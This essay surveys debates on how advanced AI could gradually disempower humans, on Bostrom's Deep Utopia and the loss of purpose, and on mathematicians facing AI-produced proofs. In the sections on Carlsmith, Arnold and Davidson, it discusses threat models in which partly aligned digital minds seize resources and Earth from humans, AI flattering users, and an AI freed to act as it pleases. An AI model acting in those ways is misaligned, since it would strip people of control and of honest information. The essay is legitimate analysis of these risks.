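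The economy, the state and culture also restrain each other, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence over all three at once. When wages fall today, workers can strike, newspapers can campaign for them, and politicians who want their votes can raise taxes on profits. But workers can't usefully strike if nobody needs their labor. If AI writes most of the news and tailors it to hold attention, a dull campaign about tax law may never reach many people. A finance ministry that gets most of its money from a few AI companies will hesitate to upset them. The companies then grow richer and can spend more on lobbying and media, which makes the next campaign harder to win.

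Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this story includes only feedbacks that make things worse. Jedlička thinks it unrealistic that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the approach of powerful AI could set off mass movements or violent conflict, and the trend could stall or reverse. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as settled, but it is less reassuring if the opposition comes late, because strikes and boycotts work only while somebody needs the protesters' labour or business.

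### Richer people with a smaller share

The distribution of wealth can shift greatly without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose one group works at a human pace, running its own businesses and checking any AI's work before acting on it. This group starts with 90% of all wealth, which grows by 2% a year. A second group delegates everything to AI and starts with 10%, which grows by 30% a year. In the table, total wealth starts at 100.

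| Years | Human-paced group's wealth | Delegating group's wealth | Human-paced group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 99 | 37 | 73% |
| 10 | 110 | 138 | 44% |
| 20 | 134 | 1,901 | 7% |
| 30 | 163 | 26,200 | 0.6% |

The delegating group overtakes the human-paced group after about nine years. After twenty years, the human-paced group is 49% richer than at the start but holds about 7% of total wealth, even though nobody stole anything and no AI disobeyed.

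The timing depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If the delegating group's wealth grew by 7% a year instead of 30%, the human-paced group's share would take about a century to fall to 7%, which would leave much more time for laws and customs to adjust. The example also assumes that nobody switches groups. In practice, many people would see their neighbours' wealth double every two or three years and stop checking the AI's work too.

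### Whether comfort is enough

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power falls even if their lives improve, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. The human-paced group has clearly suffered relative disempowerment. Whether its members should mind depends on what they want to buy and who else wants it.

Much of private life needs only a decent income. A family that is 49% richer can eat well, heat its house and see a doctor, even if other people own far more. But land stays scarce however rich people become. If its price rises in proportion to total wealth, about twentyfold in twenty years, the human-paced group can afford only about 7% as much land as at the start. Electricity could also become harder to afford if data centres outbid households for it.

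Power also matters because comfort can end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation goes. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. This would include a group living on a generous allowance that it had permanently lost the power to make anyone pay, but not a group with 7% of the wealth that could still win an election and raise taxes.

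A comfortable income makes life good now, but people without power can't count on it lasting. Some people would accept comfort without power. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter found it hard to imagine unmodified humans as anything better than house cats, living among much more powerful creatures that mostly care for them. Another commenter pointed out that a family may adore its dog and still move, without asking it, to a city where the only good flats forbid pets. In the two-group example, the owners making such decisions would at first be other people. That is some comfort, but rich people have often moved poorer people off land they wanted.

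### Competition that continues after alignment

In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. AI could likewise do all the work in service of human values, so those values might still compete even when human labour no longer can.

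The hopeful view rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that someone with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources and differ only in how they use them at the end. If that is true, kindness is no disadvantage in competing for resources.

Carlsmith doubts that this is always true. For example, a company in a town might have to keep the air breathable and the nights quiet enough for sleep. A rival with equally capable and equally obedient AI could ignore both by moving to a desert where nobody lives. The first company could not copy this strategy without giving up what it wanted to protect. Carlsmith lists frail biological humans as one such vulnerability. A refusal to lie or cheat could be another, as could a habit of stopping to consider whether a plan is wrong.

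The extreme case is what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Ordinary rivals in an arms race can negotiate because they would all prefer a truce, but a locust likes the race. The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating such agents, or to limit how fast anyone may expand. Carlsmith calls this scary, because whoever enforced the limits would need great power and might use it to stop all change. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this enforcement. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, and wanted serious precautions if attackers in space would have an advantage over defenders.

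Raymond Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, is much more pessimistic. He makes several favourable assumptions: the first superintelligences are somewhat kind, defensive systems catch the worst accidents, and Earth starts out as a protected zone. Even so, he guesses that most biological humans would die, die out or turn into something else within 10 to 80 years, and he considers 80 very unrealistic.

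His reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves. If even one family of them cares mainly about acquiring resources, its descendants will end up with more than those of less acquisitive rivals, and the greediest descendants will have the most. This does little harm while the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter. Once that runs out, Earth is still a large store of resources, and it belongs to humans, who seem as slow as plants to a fast mind. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person experiences a year as a millennium, so its values have time to change a great deal while a human parliament debates a law.

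Arnold illustrates the temptation with the video game Factorio, in which the player builds an industrial base on an inhabited planet. He tried hard not to harm the natives, but the only oil he had found was in the middle of one of their colonies, and he thought how convenient it would be if the colony weren't there. After a long search, he found oil elsewhere.

Arnold knows that a game is weak evidence about superintelligence, and he adds real empires to the comparison. The larger problem is that his scenario assumes only partly aligned AI. His evolutionary argument does not apply directly to perfectly obedient AI, which would not multiply or seize land unless somebody told it to, though an owner could do so. One commenter replied that a large advantage in power over the people they met was enough for human colonisers to behave badly, without any strange new creatures.

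Arnold accepts that superintelligences might see the danger and agree on permanent safeguards, but he insists that they do it early, before too many of them have stopped caring. Another commenter doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead, since a person watching a steam engine in 1712 could not have designed a route to a permanently good future. That is a fair objection to detailed plans, but some simple rules, such as a limit on how fast digital minds may copy themselves, would require little foresight.

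### Communities that opt out

People who dislike all this might live apart, as the Amish do. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, mostly without cars or mains electricity, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. They show that people can choose a slower life and flourish beside much richer human neighbours, though this may not hold if the neighbours are AIs.

Much of what protects the Amish comes from outside their communities. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Congress has exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security. Ordinary property law protects their farms. Outsiders buy their furniture and food, and serve in the police and army that defend them. The Amish also use very little of the country's land, so everyone else gives up almost nothing by leaving them alone.

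Several of these protections would weaken if most wealth belonged to people who delegated everything to AI. Suppose an Amish farm is worth $1 million and pays 1% in property tax, or $10,000 a year. If land prices rose twentyfold, the tax would rise to about $200,000, while the farm's income might have risen by half. The family would have to sell, even though it had never wanted to move and nobody had threatened it. Outsiders would also lose more by leaving the community alone, because they could build something very profitable on its land.

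Kulveit and colleagues expect that the chance to opt out will fade in this way, and they compare such enclaves with Indigenous cultures. American history supports the comparison. Between 1887 and 1934, the land held by Native American tribes fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Much of the loss was legal, because Congress split communal land into individual plots, opened what was left over to settlers, and let many owners sell their plots or lose them for unpaid tax.

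To last, an enclave would therefore need land that no member could sell and no government could tax. It would also need somebody, perhaps a state or an AI guardian, to limit the heat, noise and pollution that outsiders sent across the boundary, and to enforce those limits against even the richest people or AI systems in the world. One of Arnold's readers noted that if a region could be defended perfectly, people who lost the race outside would lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. Nobody knows whether such a defence is possible.

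The boundary would also be awkward for people inside an enclave. The Amish go to modern hospitals, and these people would presumably want some of the new medicines. They would then have hardly any influence over the outside world while depending on it for their children's health. Even a community that does without a technology such as tractors still depends on whoever guarantees its right to do so.

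### Digital minds with rights

AI systems in the two-group example own nothing and cannot vote. But people may come to believe that some AI systems are conscious, or may learn to copy human minds into computers, and a society could then grant rights to digital minds. A law against treating them cruelly would change most people's lives very little, but giving them the right to vote and own property would change much more, because digital minds can multiply quickly.

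If the United States made a million digital minds citizens and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the country's 340 million people within nine months. Anyone rich enough to pay for the computers could win an election by copying their digital supporters. The country could limit copying, or give each family of copies a single vote. Either rule would keep human voters in a majority for longer, but it would be hard to defend to digital citizens, who would be restricted only because they are easy to copy.

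Payments to citizens would have the same problem. A national fund that paid $50,000 a year to each of 340 million people could pay only about $4,500 each if 3.4 billion digital citizens joined them. One critic commenting on Davidson's notes imagined people exploiting such a scheme with frozen embryos legally attached to AI brains.

Davidson expects digital workers to remain poor. Someone will make another copy whenever it can earn more than it costs to run, so wages will fall to the price of the computing. Such workers could not save, so humans would still own nearly everything. A critic answered that, by the same reasoning, no company could ever grow. Both have a point, since most digital workers might earn no more than their running costs, but a few with a good invention or a head start could reinvest their profits and soon become very rich.

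Digital citizens might not vote against human interests, because each generation could expect a faster one to follow and would want strong protections for slower minds, including a right to keep their property and homes. That gives people a reason to set the precedent early by treating digital minds decently. But this protection depends on digital minds looking far enough ahead, and on later generations respecting a bargain they did not make.

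### Warnings, ownership and taxes

Davidson makes the most detailed case against gradual disempowerment. He agrees that most people could lose power, but thinks that if AI is well aligned, the few who own it or run the leading states will keep theirs. He guesses that every human losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

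Davidson first argues that aligned advisers would warn people. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful superintelligent assistants telling them where their rivalry was heading, and there are few enough of these leaders to make a deal. Kulveit replied in the comments that an institution's AI will serve the institution, whose nominal head often has less control than it seems. Another critic suggested that some leaders would knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases. Davidson himself says that companies might stop selling AI that is honest on sensitive topics if users prefer AI that flatters them and their politics. Warnings would help much more against a danger nobody had noticed than against one that people already knew about and profited from.

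Davidson's point about ownership is stronger. People can share in AI's growth without delegating their whole lives to it. Suppose the human-paced group in the two-group example puts a tenth of its wealth into AI-run companies growing at 30% a year and lives as before on the rest. After twenty years it holds about 49% of the total instead of 7%. An owner could also tell an AI to make as much money as possible and then spend it on the owner's town.

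That works as long as the owners can buy the right companies and keep them. Kulveit doubts that ordinary investors could choose well during such an upheaval. A critic writing on his behalf added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Nominal ownership may also mean little. Kulveit noted that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how they are spent. Another reader replied that English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than quiet drift, as when Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. The reader is right about the history, which suggests that owners would probably notice and resist before they became figureheads, although they could still lose, as Charles did.

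Finally, states could tax and redistribute. If a government took 20% of the delegating group's gains each year and gave it to the human-paced group, the human-paced group's share would stop falling at about 21%. A tax of 47% would hold it at half. Several countries already tax high earners more heavily than this. These figures hold only if the tax doesn't slow growth or drive wealth abroad.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution relies on the state staying responsive to people it no longer needs. A cut like the one in Alaska would be much worse for people with no wages to fall back on. Davidson suggests using the tax to give everybody a stake in the market and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new vote every year, though it would still depend on courts to enforce their ownership.

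Davidson also thinks people can deal with the problem as it appears, because it would come slowly and capable AI could help. The two-group example suggests some caution. After five years the human-paced group still holds 73% of the wealth and could probably pass the tax easily, but it is richer than ever and may see no reason to do so. After twenty years the need for the tax is obvious, but the people who would have to pay it hold 93% of the wealth.

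## Bostrom's solved world: what people do when nothing needs doing

If people kept their votes and property, taxed AI's profits and shared the money fairly, they might then run out of things that needed doing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) about this possibility. His best-known earlier book was about how superintelligence could go wrong, but here he assumes that people build it safely and use it well. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), he said he leaves aside how they manage this because somebody ought to ask what comes next. He also said that he wasn't trying to sell utopia, and that some of its implications look disconcerting.

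### Five kinds of utopia

Bostrom distinguishes five kinds of utopia, each removing more practical difficulties than the one before. The table lists them in the order Smith uses in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*.

| Kind of utopia | What has changed | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Laws and customs are much better | Nearly everything they do now |
| Post-scarcity | Resources are plentiful | Work to turn them into things people want |
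| Post-work | Machines do all the jobs | Look after their own bodies, minds and families |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do that better too | Nothing, for any practical purpose |
| Plastic | People can remake their bodies and minds at will | Nothing, and they can also change what they want |

Medieval peasants dreamed of the second kind. In their Land of Cockaigne, as Cuthbertson describes it in *AI and the meaning of life*, the walls were sausages and the sky rained cheese. Many people now have enough food to live in something like it, but few of them would call it paradise. Smith illustrates the later stages with Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth. In a post-instrumental utopia, machines would clean his teeth before he noticed they were dirty.

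A post-work utopia would have to remove only one of the six features of ordinary life, paid work. A plastic utopia would also end ordinary bodies and lifespans. Bostrom's "solved world" is a plastic utopia. It depends on technological maturity, the point at which people have developed nearly every physically possible technology. Bostrom thinks that point might come soon after superintelligence.

Smith objects that Bostrom mostly neglects class, and asks whom the utopia would be for. This would be a serious criticism of a forecast, but Bostrom is asking what life would be like if people had already settled such questions fairly. A harder problem is that abundance depends on how many people share it. If settlers spread out from Earth at a constant speed, the volume of space they can reach grows with the cube of time, so it increases eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000. A population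 that doubled every century would grow 1,024-fold over the same period. Even a solved world would therefore have to limit births and the copying of digital minds, and somebody would have to enforce the limit. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* rightly criticizes Bostrom for raising this problem without making clear how uncomfortable the solution would be.

### Beyond leisure

The loss of jobs alone doesn't worry Bostrom much. He would change schools to teach enjoyment and appreciation more than usefulness, and he hopes adults would fill their days with art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Retired people and children already live without jobs, and few people think their lives are pointless. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds this part of the book persuasive in his review, also titled *Deep Utopia*.

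People have had little practice at living without needing to work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected that a century of growth would leave them with hardly any need to work. Bostrom roughly estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then, and they have used most of the gains from growth to consume more.

Bostrom calls the end of jobs "shallow redundancy". What concerns him more is "deep redundancy", in which leisure loses its practical point as well. A retired woman might go to the gym to stay strong, study Italian so that she can talk to people in Naples, and look after her grandson because he needs looking after. A post-instrumental world would offer a quicker way to each result:

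- Exercise. Tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and she would be fitter than any gym could make her.
- Study. A machine could put Italian directly into her brain. It would have to read billions or trillions of connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and then change them without damaging her memories or her personality. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom calls this a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, he says, the best method is still to read, think and talk.
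- Raising children. A superintelligent AI could build a better carer than any parent or grandparent. Bostrom writes that parents who indulged in "DIY parenting" might then be slightly harming their children.

The claim about parents is the hardest to accept, and Bostrom qualifies it. He told Bi that a relationship between two particular people has a value that would disappear if a robot replaced one of them, even if the robot were a perfect copy and nobody noticed. A child may also care that his real father came to the school play, in which case a better substitute would harm him. Still, the writer Calum Chace points out that raising children would fill a smaller share of a longer life. Eighteen years is almost a quarter of an 80-year life, 12% of a 150-year life, and less than 2% of a 1,000-year life.

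In a plastic utopia, the grandmother could also remove her wish to be strong or to see the boy. Bostrom told The Creative Process that this power over human nature would be an even more profound change than the end of work.

### The problem of purpose

On the podcast, Bostrom suggested thinking of purpose as a worthwhile aim that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. With that definition, the worry about a solved world becomes an argument:

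1. People have purpose only if some worthwhile result depends on their effort.
2. In a post-instrumental world, machines could bring about every worthwhile result without human effort, and do it better.
3. So no worthwhile result would depend on anyone's effort, and nobody would have purpose.
4. A life without purpose lacks something important.
5. So every life in a solved world would lack something important, however pleasant it was.

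Bostrom disputes the claim about machines because he thinks some results are worthwhile only if a particular person brings them about. He also thinks that a life could lack something important and still be much better than the lives people lead now. Others would deny that purpose matters so much. Bayesian Investor notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and is puzzled that Bostrom mentions this only briefly.

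### Bostrom's five layers

Bostrom's own answer has five layers, starting with pleasure. People could use very good drugs, or change their brains directly, to feel wonderful all the time. He calls this intellectually uninteresting but thinks it might be the most important layer. It could replace whatever people enjoy about their work, but it wouldn't mean they had achieved anything. That is one reason many people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person wants. Bostrom suspects that people who look down on such pleasure would change their minds if they tried it. They might, but that wouldn't prove their earlier view wrong, because trying heroin also changes people's minds.

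The next layer is richness of experience. People would take pleasure in things such as a painting, a proof or another person's goodness, and better brains would let them appreciate far more in each. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, points out that literary scholars already live rather like this, and nobody calls their lives meaningless. This layer could replace much of what people get from study, but if they had nothing else, they would only observe and appreciate.

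People who live very long lives might also run out of interesting things to do. Chace recounts Bostrom's example from a Greg Egan novel, in which a man rewires his brain to delight in carving furniture legs and makes hundreds of thousands of them. His life is extremely boring, though he never feels bored. Bostrom answers that some pleasures don't wear out. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

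The third layer adds activities that people do for their own sake, such as birdwatching or building sandcastles. A robot could build a better sandcastle, but this doesn't matter because people don't build sandcastles out of need. People would be doing things again, but they would not yet have anything to work towards, such as a goal that takes years of training.

Artificial purposes supply the long-term goal. Bostrom's example is golf, where the goal has to include the rule that only a club may move the ball, because otherwise a golfer could carry it to each hole. People in a solved world could likewise set out to climb a mountain without help from their machines. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued in the 1970s that in utopia there would be nothing left to do but play games. Games can restore ambition,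 skill and the risk of failure, but they can't make anyone need the result the way a patient needs a surgeon to finish an operation.

Bostrom looks to other people and to traditions for purposes that matter to someone else. Suppose Ben asks his friend Anna to speak at his wedding. An AI could write a better speech, but Ben wants to hear what Anna thinks, so only she can give it. A family that fasts on Yom Kippur can't have robots fast for them. These purposes are real in a way that golf's are not, because Anna did not invent hers. Bostrom lists priests, prostitutes and politicians among the paid roles that might survive for a similar reason.

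This layer can't replace usefulness to strangers. An engineer who designs a water system helps a hundred thousand people she will never meet, while Anna's speech matters to one wedding party. In a plastic utopia, Ben could also edit away his wish to hear from Anna. He probably wouldn't, because people who care about their friends don't usually want to stop, but Anna's purpose would still depend on his choosing to keep that wish.

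### What would really be lost

Bostrom accepts that his five layers leave a gap. He discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Lives in a solved world fall short by that standard if machines would have produced the value anyway. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people could do better in utopia than now. He develops a theory of meaning that allows for this.

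Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory permits meaningful lives in utopia, without defending that theory against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how to weigh extra pleasure and beauty against a loss of meaning, so nobody can say whether the gains would make up for the loss.

Some losses of purpose seem clearly worth accepting. A mother whose child has leukaemia has plenty of purpose, and she would give it up at once for a cure. Bostrom says that ending such suffering might be reason enough to want a solved world. A carpenter's case is different, because his usefulness doesn't depend on anyone suffering. He would lose the pride of making tables that people need, and he might reasonably regret that even if he was happier overall.

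Bostrom hopes that people would then find it easier to notice "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors, upholding traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs hide these values as the sun hides the stars during the day. Many people take more interest in family history or religion once they retire. It is much less certain that such interests could be enough for a whole life, because most retired people also have someone who depends on them.

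### Real danger, and machines that hold back

Alexander treats the five layers as replies to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. He finds the later ones a little gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be miserable unless another climbs Everest. The climber would then have a real reason to climb, but only because someone arranged it.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much weightlifters could lift in two years' time. If everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor could buy the best one. This is a strong objection to sport as a spectacle but a weaker one to taking part, because most marathon runners already know that they won't win and roughly how long they will take. He has similar doubts about religion, since a superintelligence might work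 out which faith, if any, was true, and going to church could then feel like an administrative duty. Families might still celebrate religious festivals, as many nonbelievers do now.

Alexander's favorite idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have zones where utopia doesn't apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. But she might change her mind as she fell and beg for rescue, and people would have to decide beforehand whether the machines should save her. Alexander notes that this gives the residents of utopia something to argue about. Politics might be another purpose that survives, if people still have the final say.

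Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that machines hold back everywhere. In his Fun Theory posts of 2008 and 2009, he argued that a good future should keep people challenged and let them live by their own strength. A superintelligence, he wrote, could change the background rules of life to prevent the worst things, then let people steer their own lives instead of granting their every request. He also disliked the idea of kindly machines doing everything important while humans watched.

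On this plan the machines could bring about every worthwhile result but wouldn't, so human effort would still make a difference. But people would know the machines were holding back. If a flood ruined a farm and the AI could have stopped it, the farmer's neighbours would demand that it stop the next one. They would usually be right to, and each exception would leave people with less to do.

The philosopher John Danaher is more willing to give up real stakes. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He worries more about machines taking over science or the care of others, because that would cut the link between what people do and what gets better in the world. People could try to keep the link by merging with machines, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they turn to games and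 other activities whose outcomes matter little outside the activity. This is close to Bostrom's fourth layer. If Bostrom is right that friends and traditions also create real purposes, people would have more left to do than the activities Danaher describes.

### Mathematics after AI

Mathematicians have begun to find out what it is like when machines take over the work they care about most. According to DeepTech's Chinese report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young Mathematicians Lose Heart"), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the AI model Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. This also settled the original hypothesis, which had gone unproven for 167 years. Computers have checked the proof, but people do not yet understand its roughly 17 million lines of code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

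Shortly before that, three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in publishing.

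The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so the most worried people may have been the most likely to answer. It also doesn't clearly separate the loss of jobs from the loss of purpose. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters of respondents were losing the drive to do research because AI was advancing so fast. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 76.3%, for those who expected more trouble finding an academic post. Universities could solve much of the problem by hiring more people if it is mainly about jobs, but a permanent post would not help if it is mainly about purpose.

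One established mathematician's experience suggests that security matters a good deal. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage, and has used it to prove new theorems and proofread exams. But he already has a career's worth of his own results. A student who has never proved anything important may feel differently about letting a machine do it first. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, says the survey shows what a dying field looks like. A field can't last long without students, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from what 268 people expect to do.

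In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. AI had solved one of the biggest a week earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but the medallists regard a solution as only a stand-in for the real goal, understanding. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* ("25 Fields Medallists Issue a Joint Warning", 第一财经, 2026) explains their view that a solution normally brings new ideas, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn them. That process may break down if machines produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them.

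Mathematicians had this goal before they lost to machines. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. The goal also suits them well now, because even when a machine proves a theorem, people have to understand it for themselves. The Riemann proof leaves nearly all of that understanding to be done.

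Understanding may not give mathematicians a purpose for long, though. Once AI can also explain its proofs clearly, people will be learning mathematics instead of discovering it. In a post-instrumental world, they could have the understanding put straight into their brains, as the grandmother could with her Italian. People who still studied would do it because they enjoyed it or wanted to keep a tradition going.

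Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will look less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already accept some results whose proofs are too long for any one person to fully understand. He is right about the history, but people wrote those proofs over decades, and many of them understood the parts they wrote, which nobody can yet say of the 17 million lines.

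In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) defines mathematics as a human practice, so it would end if people stopped doing it, however many theorems machines produced. That definition doesn't give governments a reason to fund mathematicians. But people might still pay for human mathematics after they no longer needed its results, just as cities pay for orchestras even though recordings are nearly free. They would probably pay for fewer mathematicians than they do now.

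### Chess players and lottery winners

Chess players have lived with this since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. As Katja Grace's readers pointed out, people still enjoy the game. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, although many of those accounts are inactive. Players forbid help from computers during a game, which is the sort of rule Bostrom's artificial purposes need.

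Club players lost little when computers surpassed the best humans, because they never expected to be the best and nobody relied on their play. It was harder for Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, who lost a match to an AI in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became number one, there would be an entity he couldn't defeat. Research mathematicians are more like Lee than like club players, because they hope to discover things nobody knows. Later generations may take up mathematics as people now take up chess, without ever having hoped to make discoveries.

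The best evidence on life without the need to earn comes from lotteries, because chance decides who gets the money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Large winners were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, and the difference did not appear to fade over time. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Other research on Swedish winners found that they cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or about $5,000 a year for a $500,000 win, so most evidently kept working.

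These people coped well with not having to earn, but their employers and customers still needed them. The lottery is therefore much better evidence about shallow redundancy than about deep redundancy. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, in which some people got paid work and others got about the same money for nothing. Those with work felt considerably better, while the money alone made little difference, and about two thirds of the workers were willing to carry on without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill a day, so people with every possible pastime might miss work less. Even so, the result suggests that being paid to do nothing is not enough.

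### People who can rewrite themselves

All this evidence concerns people with ordinary minds. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis objects that a plastic utopia would contain hardly any such people. People who could change their bodies, feelings and desires with a thought would want to, and before long most inhabitants would no longer be human. Advice about golf and wedding speeches would mean little to them. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Bostrom's list suits academics in rich Western countries, and that other cultures have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Beings far more advanced than people today would be even stranger.

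These predictions are hard to dispute. But people with ordinary minds will decide whether to begin these changes, and they need to know whether the result could be something they want. Ceasing to be human is also not obviously a loss. Joe Carlsmith, on his blog Hands and Cities, argues that the case for enhancing human abilities is extremely strong, if people do it ethically and safely. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's advice to look for the best trajectory instead of the best final state, which would let people change by steps they approve of at the time.

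Approving each step doesn't guarantee that anyone would approve of the result. Suppose a woman edits her mind once a year, and each edit preserves 99% of what she cared about before. After 69 years, only half of her original concerns are left. Ordinary people also change a great deal between the ages of five and seventy, and few of them regret it. But they change partly in response to illness, work and other people's demands. In a solved world she would face few such pressures, so her edits would follow whatever she already happened to want.

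In principle she could undo all of the edits, which makes a plastic utopia look like the easiest of these futures to reverse. But she would have to want to, and if one edit had removed her dislike of an easy life, she would have no reason to restore that dislike.

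## A society that postpones irreversible choices

A woman who edits away her dislike of an easy life may never want that dislike back, and a whole society could make the same kind of mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill therefore thinks people should not commit to any final state, including Bostrom's solved world, until they understand much better what they would be choosing. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes the intermediate stage he wants instead, which he calls viatopia. It is a society well placed to reach an excellent future even if nobody in it yet knows what that future should be. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but do know that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

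MacAskill rejects utopianism because, since Plato's *Republic*, people have confidently designed perfect societies that later generations found appalling, and he expects today's designs to fare no better. He also thinks it is not enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". That works well for a town that can repair its school this year and its flood defences next year. But if AI could soon cure most diseases and also design terrible weapons, a government would have to decide whether to speed AI up for the cures or slow it down because of the weapons. A government aiming for viatopia would choose the option that left people better able to steer society later.

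MacAskill bases his account of what such a society needs on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds that many different futures should remain possible, that better arguments should tend to win, and that nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily. He calls the list provisional. Few people would object to any of these goals, but they can conflict. For example, the fastest route to abundance may be dangerous, and the list doesn't specify how much danger to accept.

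Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that people still need visions of utopia, provided they hold them with humility. This view is partly compatible with MacAskill's, because Cave also wants AI to help establish the conditions in which people can flourish. Cave is probably right that such visions motivate people, since they are more likely to campaign for an end to poverty than for keeping future options open.

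### The long reflection

Viatopia grew out of the "long reflection", an idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first reach safety, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then start creating it.

Ord calls the safety "existential security", which *What is existential security* quotes him defining as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection. Ord therefore wants the risk to keep falling. If it fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be

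(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90%

Ord thinks a steady fall is possible because an institution that reduces risk in one century can go on doing so in the next.

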